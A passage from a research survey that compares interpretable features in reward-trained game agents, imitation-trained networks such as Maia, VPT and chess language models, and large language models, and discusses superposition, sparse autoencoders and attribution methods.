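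Another follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), argues against inferring from the original result that look-ahead determines the move a network plays. Its subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", suggests that a network could work out a winning line and still play something else because of more general preferences about moves. This is compatible with what Jenner and colleagues found, because they kept only puzzles that Leela solved, which would have excluded any where it found the winning line and then rejected it. One way to look for such cases would be to run their probe on the puzzles Leela fails and check how often the winning third move is still readable.

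## Game-playing networks trained by imitation

The agents described so far learned from reward, and many of them contain detectors for familiar things, such as cheese or buzzsaws. But those findings can't show whether a network trained to copy people would learn different features. If a network that copied human CoinRun players had the same buzzsaw channel, the channel would most likely be due to the game and the convolutional design, not the reward. Testing this requires networks trained by imitation on the same games, or at least similar ones.

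### What a fair comparison would need

An imitation learner trains on recorded play. In each recorded situation, training makes the demonstrator's move more probable. This is closer to policy-gradient training than it sounds. For a move a in situation s, the basic forms of the two methods change the weights in proportion to

$$\text{imitation: } \nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\qquad\qquad \text{policy gradient: } A\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

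where π is the policy, A is the advantage, and the rest of each expression is the change that makes the move more probable. The imitator treats every recorded move as equally good. If a recorded mouse bumps into the left-hand wall of the cheese corridor, the imitator learns to bump into it too. The reward-trained agent learns to avoid the wall, because the advantage of that move is negative. It also learns from situations that it reached itself, not from those the demonstrator reached.

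An imitator can copy either a person or another network. Separating the effect of the training signal from the effect of the demonstrator would require three networks with the same architecture. The first would learn CoinRun from reward, the second would copy the first's moves, and the third would copy human players. The first two would play almost alike, so differences between their features would come mostly from the training signal. The second and third would differ in whose play they copied. Comparing only the first and third would mix the two effects.

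Raters who didn't know which network a feature came from would then label the features and predict what removing each one would do. The comparison would need several training runs of each kind of network, since AlphaZero's runs settled on different openings. It would also need to rank features by their effect on the moves, because a pure imitator has no value output to attribute to them.

No one appears to have published this experiment. Greydanus's group had Atari agents trained by reinforcement learning and others trained by imitation, but used the imitation-trained agents only to test whether heat maps could reveal a planted shortcut.

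### A Minecraft agent that first copied people

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines VPT (Video PreTraining), an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. VPT has 250 million weights and combines convolutional layers with a transformer. It first learned to imitate human players from 70,000 hours of video with automatically labeled actions. It was then trained by reinforcement learning for over 230,000 in-game hours to make a diamond pickaxe. It makes an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes and a diamond one in 2%.

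VPT takes three to ten minutes to complete the task when it succeeds, but its attention reaches back only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. Jucys and colleagues plotted the heads' attention and found that they mainly used the last three or four frames, plus a few older ones, such as a frame in which a block had just broken. They suggest that the agent uses the older frames to tell which stage of the task it is in, but they call this speculative. When they wiped the memory at every step, the agent barely managed to chop one log. So memory clearly matters, though this doesn't show that the older frames do.

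Some researchers think VPT has probably learned to play differently from people. If so, training a network to copy human moves doesn't guarantee that it will play the way people do. But VPT was designed to remember only six seconds, and a person with that limit would also have to play differently.

To see what drives VPT's decisions, the researchers replayed a 300-frame recording and, at every frame, set each of the 8,192 attention-head outputs to zero, one at a time. This changed the probability of attacking only when it was not already close to 0% or 100%. The outputs could be redundant, with many carrying the same information, but testing this would require zeroing several at once.

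The researchers used invisible blocks to hold a villager in brown clothes in place under some leaves. In about 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. By the definition used for the CoinRun and maze agents, it looks more like an error of perception, because an agent that mistakes a villager for a tree may still be pursuing the goal of getting wood. The CoinRun network similarly detected a coin in a curved background shape.

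It is also unclear whether the error comes from the human videos or from the reward. Jucys and colleagues studied only one version of VPT, from after the reward training, and repeating the test on the version from before that training would help identify the source. One run is also rarely enough to interpret such an agent. In one of their tests, VPT dropped the logs they had given it and went looking for trees on the first try, but it took over 500 episodes to do so again.

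### A student of a reward-trained agent

A Decision Transformer imitates recorded play of varying quality. It receives the current situation and a target for the total reward still to come, and it learns to choose the moves that accompanied that total in the recordings. One researcher trained a small Decision Transformer for a grid world in which the agent must reach a green square without hitting a wall or a moving obstacle. Reaching the square gives a reward of up to 1, and a collision gives a reward of -1. All the recorded games came from a PPO agent at different stages of its training, including its clumsy early attempts.

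The network has one layer with two attention heads, and takes in only the current situation and the target. With a target of 0.9, it goes to the goal. With a target of 0, it avoids both the goal and the obstacles, and with −1 it avoids the goal but not the obstacles. The researcher ablated the components one at a time, and found that removing one head made the network run into obstacles even with a target of 0.9. With a target of −1, removing the other head made it enter the goal from above, whereas removing the dense part of the layer made it enter from the left. "Avoid the goal" therefore describes the behaviour well, but no single component corresponds to it.

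The most unusual feature came from how the game describes its squares. The network receives each square as a type number and a colour number. The researcher traced how the numbers for the square directly ahead affect the choice between going forward and turning right, before the attention heads contribute anything:

$$\text{preference for forward} = 0.27\times\text{type} - 0.742\times\text{colour}$$

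| Square ahead | Type | Colour | Preference for forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This part of the network detects walls well and the goal less well, but it hardly distinguishes an obstacle from an empty square, so the rest of the network must handle obstacles. An earlier version avoided the goal as well as the obstacles. The researcher attributes this to the numbering, in which an obstacle's value is three-quarters of the goal's. A reward-trained agent given the same numbers could have the same trouble, though someone who saw only the behaviour might have attributed it to imitation.

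The researcher trained a teacher network by reward and a student network to imitate it in the same game, but analyzed only the student. The analysis was meant as a proof of concept, and the researcher had adjusted the training to make the student easier to interpret.

### Chess from written game records

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models from scratch on the text of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character of a game record without being given the board position or the rules. The larger model, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish.

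Linear probes identify the contents of each square from the model's activations with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. To test whether the model uses this information, Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. If the model then treated the piece as missing, its next moves should be legal on a board without it. This was true in 92% of cases, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The edit also blurred the model's representation of other pieces, so its effect wasn't limited to the chosen piece.

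The internal board probably comes more from the text input than from imitation. AlphaZero receives the board directly, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves.

The model's estimate of the players' skill is a better candidate for a feature caused by imitation. Weak and strong players often choose different moves in the same position, so estimating their skill helps to predict the next move. Such an estimate is much less useful to an agent that trains only against itself. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

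Karvonen also tested the skill feature, by averaging the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average for 2,000 games between weak ones. Subtracting the resulting vector from the larger model's activations cut its win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the win rate only to 72.3%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate much more, from 16.7% to 43.2%. This is probably because the random moves look like weak play and the model continues in the same style. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill.

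The model could therefore play better after a bad opening than it usually did. This follows naturally from imitation training, which rewards likely moves over good ones. "Skill" is a familiar human concept, and the vector is interpretable in the sense that we can predict from its label at least the direction of the effect of adding or subtracting it.

### Maia and Leela

Maia is a family of chess networks trained to predict the moves of human players at different levels. According to *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024), the original Maia has the same architecture as Leela but trains on human games instead of self-play. This makes the two well suited to comparing imitation with self-play, but the direct evidence concerns their moves rather than their internals. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), two Maia models chose the same move up to 79%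 of the time, far more often than any Leela or Stockfish model agreed with any other model.

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) attributes Leela's reputation for an "alien" style to the lack of human data in its training. But a strange style doesn't require strange features, since two networks could both detect forks and king safety and still weigh them differently.

Researchers have looked inside both families, but with different methods. *Maia-2* (2024) introduced a version of Maia that takes the players' ratings as input. Probing it for human concepts showed that its representation of the overall evaluation changes with the rating, while concepts that don't depend on skill stay the same. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and selected dictionaries of 16,384 features partly by how well their best features matched 93 labelled chess concepts. This selection method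 makes sense for steering, but it favours dictionaries that contain human concepts, so the result isn't a neutral measure of how closely the features match human concepts. For Leela, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also uses sparse features.

The closest match in design is *Chessformer* (2026), in which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues used the same type of transformer for two networks. Maia-3 was trained on human games and predicts 57.1% of human moves, while Leela-CF was trained on Leela's self-play games and is built to win. To find features, the researchers trained a transcoder on Maia-3 but not on Leela-CF. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. They describe the transcoder's features as highly interpretable, and many respond to forks and pins on particular squares. However, they chose two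 middle layers that had seemed the most interpretable and annotated the first 20 features from each, without blind ratings.

Even if they had, the comparison would have been between two imitators, because Leela-CF learned to match the visit counts from an earlier Leela network's search. In terms of the three-network experiment, Maia-3 copies people and Leela-CF copies a machine. Comparing them could show whether copying people makes a difference, but neither network learned directly from reward.

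*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) comes closer to that. It starts from a Leela network of this type and trains it further by self-play, rewarding it for the game's result. Probing the network before and after this training would hold the architecture fixed. But self-play starts from features learned by imitation, so the comparison could show only how reward changes those features, not what reward alone would produce.

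### Differences that skill and training method can cause

Leela is much stronger than the players Maia copies, and skill alone can change where a network does its work. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, showed this in the 23-million-weight version of Maia-3. He kept the weights fixed, changed only the rating it was told to imitate, and removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn. If head h is in layer ℓ and removing it changes a move's score by Δ, the average depth of the computation is

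$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_h \ell_h\,|\Delta_h|}{\sum_h |\Delta_h|}$$

Suppose only two heads matter, one in layer 2 with an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 5 with an effect of 0.2. The depth is (1.2 + 1.0)/0.8 = 2.75. If the effect of the deeper head grows to 0.8, the depth rises to 3.71, although the shallow head has not changed.

Litman found roughly this pattern for forks that attack the king and queen at once. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the depth of the computation increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by other pieces. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount across this range, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as influential for knight forks. Even the computation of blunders moved deeper. So if Leela computed forks in later layers than Maia, the cause could be Leela's greater skill rather than how it was trained.

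Networks trained by reward can also differ in what they represent, depending on the learning algorithm. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained DQN and PPO on the same maze, with identical networks up to the output layers, and measured how similar the activations were for pairs of positions. DQN's activations were similar for positions that play equivalent roles in the maze's branching structure, while PPO's were similar for positions that call for the same move. These groupings are quite different, since only 5% of the pairs that share a best move are also equivalent in structure. A third method, which estimates values like DQN but collects its data like PPO, gave DQN's pattern. This suggests that the difference comes from what the network learns to output rather than how the training data is collected.

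They also described the maze in words to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model. Its activations grouped positions by best move regardless of how the description was phrased, as PPO's did. Its activations grouped equivalent positions more than a simple baseline only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree. This is the closest result here to a direct comparison, because it applies one measure to both models on one task. However, it provides little evidence about the effect of the training signal, because the language model had not trained on the maze, is far larger and received text instead of pictures.

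A network trained by imitation learns mainly to choose moves, as PPO does, so its activations might resemble PPO's more than DQN's do. If they did, whether a network learns moves or values could matter more than whether it learns from reward or imitation. This remains a guess because Halvagal and colleagues had no imitation-trained network for the maze.

### What still differs in each pair

None of these pairs isolates the training signal:

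| Pair | What they share | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Original Maia and Leela | Game, architecture | Training games, skill |
| Maia-3 and Leela-CF | Game, type of architecture | Size, training games, skill, rating input; both are imitators |
| A Leela network before and after self-play tuning | Game, architecture | Training games; the tuned network starts from imitation |
| Karvonen's models and AlphaZero | Game | Architecture, input, size, training games, skill |
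| The Decision Transformer and its PPO teacher | Game | Input, range of skill; nobody has analysed the teacher |
| VPT before and after reward training | Game, architecture | Training data, skill; the later version starts from imitation |

Starting with CoinRun would take fewer resources than starting with chess or Minecraft. Hilton's group has published its reward-trained network, which could generate enough demonstrations to train a copy with the same five layers by imitation. If the copy finished about as many levels as the original, the two networks would match in skill, size and training frames. Researchers could then remove the buzzsaw detector from each network and compare how often the two agents run into buzzsaws.

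## Comparison with the features found in language models

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote. Interpretability researchers have studied them more than any other networks trained by imitation, so they are the obvious standard for judging whether agents trained only on reward have strange internal features. But the comparison is imperfect because a language model differs from a CoinRun agent in much more than its training signal.

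### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Early work on language networks often looked at one neuron at a time. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Many neurons in modern language models are harder to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron may respond to unrelated things such as French text, baseball scores and recipes.

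The usual explanation is superposition, which *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) defines as the compression of many features into a limited number of dimensions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but the network needs to represent three topics. It can give each topic a direction, with the three directions spread evenly around a circle:

$$\text{French}=(1,\ 0),\quad \text{baseball}=(-0.5,\ 0.87),\quad \text{recipes}=(-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

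A later layer detects a topic by multiplying the two activations by the matching components of that topic's direction, adding the products and setting negative totals to zero. For a French text the activations are (1, 0), and the totals are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, so only French stays above zero. For a French recipe the activations are (0.5, −0.87), and the totals for French and recipes are both 0.5, half what each would be if it occurred alone. If all three topics occur together, their contributions to the activations cancel and the network detects none of them.

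The scheme therefore works well only if the topics rarely appear together, which is true of most topics in most text. It also makes the neurons hard to label, since the second neuron is positive for baseball and negative for recipes. DuPlessie, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, notes that researchers have proved that superposition occurs in toy models but only conjecture that it occurs in many large ones.

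If the conjecture is right, the useful units are directions, and researchers have to find them. Sparse autoencoders learn a long list of directions, called a dictionary. For the two neurons above, a good dictionary would have three entries. The mathematics goes back to work on sparse coding in the 1990s. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of weights by mid-2024.

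The dictionaries have known faults. Barez and colleagues list dead features, which never activate, and duplicated ones. In feature splitting, the dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one does. The learned features can also depend on the random initialization. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a paper titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". The dictionary used in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had 12,288 features, for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and left about half of the variance in the layer's activations unexplained. It's therefore safer to treat a dictionary as one way of dividing up the activations than as a list of everything the network contains.

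### Attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs are meant to show how a model gets from one feature to the next on a single prompt, which a dictionary of features doesn't explain. Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and answers "Austin". Researchers list the features that were active, estimate how much each contributed to later features and to the answer, and drop the weak links. The remaining graph might lead from a Dallas feature to a Texas feature and from there to "Austin". They can then suppress the Texas feature and see whether the answer changes.

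In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a different tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. If h is the model's vector of activations in layer ℓ at token t, they compute

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

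The derivative measures how a small change in layer ℓ shifts the final layer at the same or a later token, t′. Averaging it over token positions and 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to one context. The matrix W_U then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the few highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the copied sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, "nine" in later ones and then "seven", although none of these words appeared in the output. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" before the model answered, and when they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories,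 such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five outputs 88% of the time.

The paper compares these representations to a global workspace, a concept from a theory about which information in the brain is available for report and reasoning, and takes no position on whether the model has experiences. The swaps matter more than the theory for the comparison with game agents. Someone who knows only the label "rugby" can predict what the edit will do, so these directions are readable in the same way as the buzzsaw channel in CoinRun.

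### Why one channel is often enough on a grid

Researchers found the cheese channels, the buzzsaw detector and the Sokoban path channels without dictionary learning, partly because a convolutional channel has a cell for every place on the map. The network only has to represent what can be true of a single place, so it doesn't need separate features for a box on the left and a box on the right.

A network that plays Sokoban has few features to represent. Each square can contain a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The plan may also have a box or the agent leave the square in one of four directions, either soon or much later, which adds 16 possibilities. The network has 96 channels for these 20 or so features, so it has little need for superposition, which lets a network store more features than it has units.

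A language model has one vector for each token, much as the Sokoban network has 96 numbers for each square. But a word in context can have far more properties than a square, including its part of speech, the topic and language of the text, whether the speaker is joking, and whether the word is in a line of faulty code. Each of these matters for only a small part of the training text, which is when superposition works best.

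The way layers combine also affects whether a feature lines up with a single channel or coordinate. A convolutional layer usually sets negative numbers to zero in each channel separately, which preserves a feature that has its own channel but distorts a mixture. A language model's main vector, the residual stream, has no such step. Layers read from it and add to it through matrices, so rotating all those vectors and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's computation almost unchanged. Nothing there pushes a feature to line up with a single coordinate. However, the neurons in the model's dense layers do have a similar nonlinear step, and many of them are still polysemantic, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

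A network with enough channels to represent each feature separately doesn't necessarily do so. The Heist agent has only four kinds of target and 32 channels in a layer, but its targets still share channels. A channel that responds to a single feature also isn't necessarily the only one that represents it. The CoinRun agent kept most of its ability to avoid buzzsaws after researchers deleted its buzzsaw detector.

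### A sparse autoencoder for Ms. Pac-Man

If single channels are often readable, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may add little. Researchers reported that sparse autoencoders did not work well in Sokoban, and in Heist the learned features failed to separate the agent's targets. DuPlessie's undated study has the most favourable result in an agent trained from scratch, and DuPlessie describes it as the first to apply a sparse autoencoder to a deep Q-network.

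The network plays Ms. Pac-Man on the Atari. It takes in one colour frame, with no memory of earlier ones, and estimates the return from each of nine joystick positions. It chooses a move every fifth frame. It has three convolutional layers, three dense layers and fewer than 880,000 weights. DuPlessie trained it for 20,000 games with the score as its reward.

The ghosts' movements depend only on what the player does, so a network could do well by memorising one perfect sequence of moves. To discourage this, DuPlessie made some moves random, starting at 15% and falling to 3.75% during training, and repeated the previous move 25% of the time. The trained agent averaged 2,227 points. Without the repeats, every game was identical and scored 2,130. The agent sometimes went for power-ups when in danger, as a person would, but often failed to avoid enemies it could easily have escaped.

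DuPlessie then recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer over another 20,000 games and trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on them. For each frame, the autoencoder keeps the 50 most active features and sets the rest to zero. This layer feeds straight into the nine outputs, so a feature's effect on the estimated returns is simple to compute:

$$\Delta Q = z\,W d$$

Here z is the feature's strength, d is its direction and W is the matrix of output weights. The pattern over the nine joystick positions is always the same and only its size changes. DuPlessie called a feature interpretable if the frames that activated it had something recognisable in common and its effect on the moves made sense for those frames.

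Feature 55, for example, was active on 1.05% of frames, when the player was travelling left along the bottom of the screen. It made the agent more likely to go up or keep going left, and less likely to turn back, which is sensible because the player has just cleared the corridor behind it. Feature 1410 was active on 2.39% of frames, when the player was losing its last life anywhere on the screen. It made the agent more likely to push the joystick up and to the right, although the game ignores the joystick at that point.

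DuPlessie's conclusion that the network had learned a concept with no benefit in training seems doubtful. A deep Q-network learns to predict future reward, and there is none after the last life, so recognising the end of the game helps it make accurate predictions even though no move can affect the score. The CoinRun agent's value output gave rise to similar features. The result does show that a network can represent an event even when that information isn't needed to choose a move.

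The study is weaker evidence for superposition. About 80% of the features never activated during 1,000 test games, leaving roughly 410 live features, fewer than the layer's 512 neurons. With 50 features active on every frame, the average live feature is active about 12% of the time, and DuPlessie regards features above 10% as unlikely to be interpretable. A few very active features may account for much of that average, and many others fell in the favourable range. But DuPlessie judged several features by hand, presented two, and reported no comparison with single neurons, so one of the 512 neurons might have tracked the last life just as well.

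Feature 55 suggests that a dictionary could help in dense layers. A dense layer has no spatial map, so it needs separate representations for moving left along the bottom and moving left along the top. The number of things to represent grows quickly when the layer has to encode position itself. The maze in these games also never changes, which gives the network many chances to learn facts about particular corridors.

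Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to a small transformer that receives the board as a list of tokens instead of a picture. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent sorts nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules assigns each shape to a bucket. The two rules never assign a shape to the same bucket, so a rejected first move reveals which rule is in force. The agent learned first by imitating a scripted program's successful moves and then from reward, so it wasn't trained from scratch.

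One feature was active when the agent opened an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, a guess that was right about half the time. Another was active when the agent correctly sent squares to bucket 2 under the other rule. Both features correspond to parts of a strategy, which makes them more abstract than a detector for circles. Tan and colleagues also selected, for each bucket, every feature that was at least 80% precise. At least one of those features was active on every decision to use that bucket. But the agent chose the bucket only 51% of the time when at least one feature in the group was active, because the false alarms of many features add up. The dictionary has more than 8,700 features for a task with eight pairs of shape and bucket. Its training also included a term that made the features predict the agent's choices, which encourages features that match actions. Tan and colleagues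 report no edits to the features, so these labels don't yet have the kind of experimental support that the buzzsaw label has.

### Explaining every input or a single prompt

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that, as far as they know, nobody has described a network as complex as their Sokoban agent in as much detail. They measure detail by the size of an explanation's causal graph, which shows the distinct steps and the links between them. By this standard, researchers have very thoroughly explained toy networks that add numbers, but those networks are much simpler. In image classifiers, researchers have labelled many features but explained only a small part of the network at the level of the weights. Language models are more complex than the Sokoban agent, but the algorithms researchers have found in them are smaller.

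They name the work of Lindsey and colleagues as one possible exception, because its many attribution graphs would together form a larger graph than theirs. They exclude it because each of those graphs relies on measured effects and applies only to its own prompt, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

The kernel that extends "right" by one square has the same weights on every board, so the Sokoban account can be used to predict behavior on levels that nobody has examined. For example, it correctly predicted that stronger kernels would carry a plan further across boards larger than any in training. A language model's attribution graph for a question about Dallas may not hold for a question about Miami, or even for the same question in other words.

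The explanation as a whole isn't valid for every input, although the kernel is. Researchers labelled the channels from their behaviour on ordinary levels, and the clean extension kernels are averages over many messier ones. On any particular level, the activations determine whether a path grows, loses to a competing path or runs into a wall. The explanation is also incomplete, since about a fifth of the channels have no label and the agent does worse without the memory of the channels outside the plan.

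The explanation is most complete close to the output. Edits to the channels that mark the next move changed the agent's action as intended in 98.9% of cases, and edits to the pooled copies of those channels did so in 99.7%. Edits to the channels that plan the agent's own steps worked only about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the test including moments when the agent was pushing a box, since those channels have no influence then. If so, the labels are more accurate than they appear from the success rate. High scores are also easiest to get near the output, because little computation is left to explain there.

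Taufeeque and colleagues' claim to lead is plausible for networks of about a million weights, but the comparison with language models doesn't establish it. They don't count the steps in their own graph or in anyone else's. They also compare a detailed account of one task with many short accounts of different tasks, and whether depth matters more than breadth depends on what the explanation is for. A fairer measure would be how much behaviour an explanation can reproduce by itself. For Sokoban, someone could write a program that follows only the published description and count how often it chooses the same move as the network. For a language model, the same test would need a random sample of prompts, including those whose graphs nobody could interpret.

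### Where the labels come from

Features in language models usually look like familiar concepts, but the way researchers label them makes this likely. Researchers collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and look for a common theme, often using another language model to write the label. People wrote most of those passages, so researchers can nearly always find a theme that people recognize. The label describes only the strongest examples, so it can still mislead in the same way as the coin label in CoinRun.

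Every label the Jacobian lens gives is a token from the vocabulary, so a concept with no word would appear as several loosely related tokens or as noise. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses concepts that take several tokens to express, and they report that its results are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The part of the activations it can describe accounts for at most 10% of their variance.

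Much of the other 90% may be ordinary processing, such as grammar, that the model uses without being about to mention it, so being unlabelled does not make it alien. Even for a familiar human concept, most of the representation lies outside the part that the lens describes. When Gurnee and colleagues extracted a vector for a single concept, a median of only 6–7% of its variance lay inside that part. This small share nevertheless had most of the effect on the model's reports. Swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

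Word labels can also suggest more than has been measured. In safety tests, the lens sometimes gave "panic", which Gurnee and colleagues describe as an emotional reaction. The lens measures a tendency to produce the word "panic". That tendency may come with other things people associate with panic, such as hasty decisions, but each of those needs its own test. A buzzsaw label is less likely to mislead in this way, because readers take it to refer to an object rather than an emotion.

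Researchers label features in game-playing agents by what is drawn on the screen, and the main danger is that they name a feature after the nearest object and look no further. The coin label was a poor guide to where the CoinRun agent would go, and the Pong agents' heat maps did not reveal that the agents were following the opponent. A feature that depends on timing or on a background landmark may look meaningless to someone searching for objects. Researchers can therefore easily dismiss an unfamiliar feature in a game-playing agent as noise, whereas in a language model they can easily mistake one for something familiar.

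A count of labelled features can't show which kind of network uses concepts less familiar to people. The chess study with four grandmasters used a better method, because it let experts try to recognise an idea and measured whether they could use it. A comparable study of a language model would have to find features that help the model with a task, teach them to specialists by example and check whether the specialists already knew them.

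### Separating the causes

Features in language models could be entangled because of the models' size, the variety of their tasks, the lack of a map, or training by imitation. A maze agent differs from a language model in all of these ways, so the contrast between the two can't be attributed to the training signal.

The most direct evidence about the training signal comes from language models that first learn by imitation and then train on reward. In these models, reward seems to change few features. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of the same base models on the same data, some by imitating a teacher's worked solutions and others by reward for correct answers. Imitation produced many features that were nearly absent from the base model, and reward produced few. Du and colleagues used one fixed dictionary to track features through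 600 steps of reward training on mathematics. Only about ten features changed greatly, mostly ones for formatting such as line breaks and answer markers. Answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but correct answers in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the strengthened features to the model from before reward training raised the share of correct, properly marked answers to 19.2%, so these features were enough to reproduce the formatting gain. Much longer training did improve the mathematics, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Shi and colleagues also edited a small set of features that seemed to carry the benefits of reward to other subjects. However, their main tests used only questions that the base model had failed and the rewarded model had solved, so disabling features could only lower the rewarded model's score and strengthening them could only raise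 the base model's. Du and colleagues could have missed new features, because their dictionary left half of the variance unexplained, and they announce a synthetic test for new features without giving its results. Neither study shows which features reward would produce from random weights, because the base models already had features for it to strengthen.

A network's size affects how researchers can study it. One person can look at every channel of the CoinRun network, but nobody can inspect the larger model that Shi and colleagues used unit by unit, because it has 7 billion weights, more than 5,000 times as many as the Sokoban agent. Larger networks aren't necessarily harder to interpret, though. DuPlessie cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoder features became easier to interpret as language models grew.

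The effect of the task is easier to study in games. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Atari agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights, so only the later layers could learn. Of the 64 neurons in the first dense layer, between 1 and 11 were active for Pong, 19 to 26 for Breakout and about 42 for Space Invaders. Agents used more neurons for more complicated games, and tests with different layer widths suggested that the number of active neurons wasn't just a fixed share of those available.

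By contrast, agents with ordinary, trainable convolutions had 55 to 64 of their 64 neurons active under matched conditions. Norton also compared the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions the activity varies in. In a later dense layer, a trainable agent had 51 active neurons but a ratio of only about 3.6, while agents with frozen convolutions had 17 to 25 active neurons and a ratio of 10 to 14. Most of the variation in those 51 neurons therefore lay along a few shared directions. The ratio gives most weight to the largest variations, so it may miss smaller features, but the result suggests that one feature can be spread over many neurons even in an agent that plays a single simple game.

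Varied training data may also make features easier to interpret but more entangled. The diversity hypothesis from CoinRun predicts that varied data lead to features that people can interpret, and few kinds of data are as varied as human text. But a language model trained on such varied text has far more to represent than it has neurons. Its features could therefore be clear but tangled together in its neurons, and researchers hope to separate them with a dictionary.

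Spatial layout is the hardest of these causes to isolate because nearly all the readable agents have it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) assumes that robot controllers also mix many quantities in every coordinate. If so, this mixing isn't specific to text. But the paper states this as background without measuring it, and those controllers also take written instructions, which could contribute to the mixing.

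The chess engine Leela is an intermediate case between small reinforcement learning agents and language models. It is a transformer, like most language models, but it has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues could therefore show, without first learning a dictionary of features, that the activations for a particular square stored information about a future move. Later researchers used sparse features to describe what the activations for a square represent, as they do for language models.
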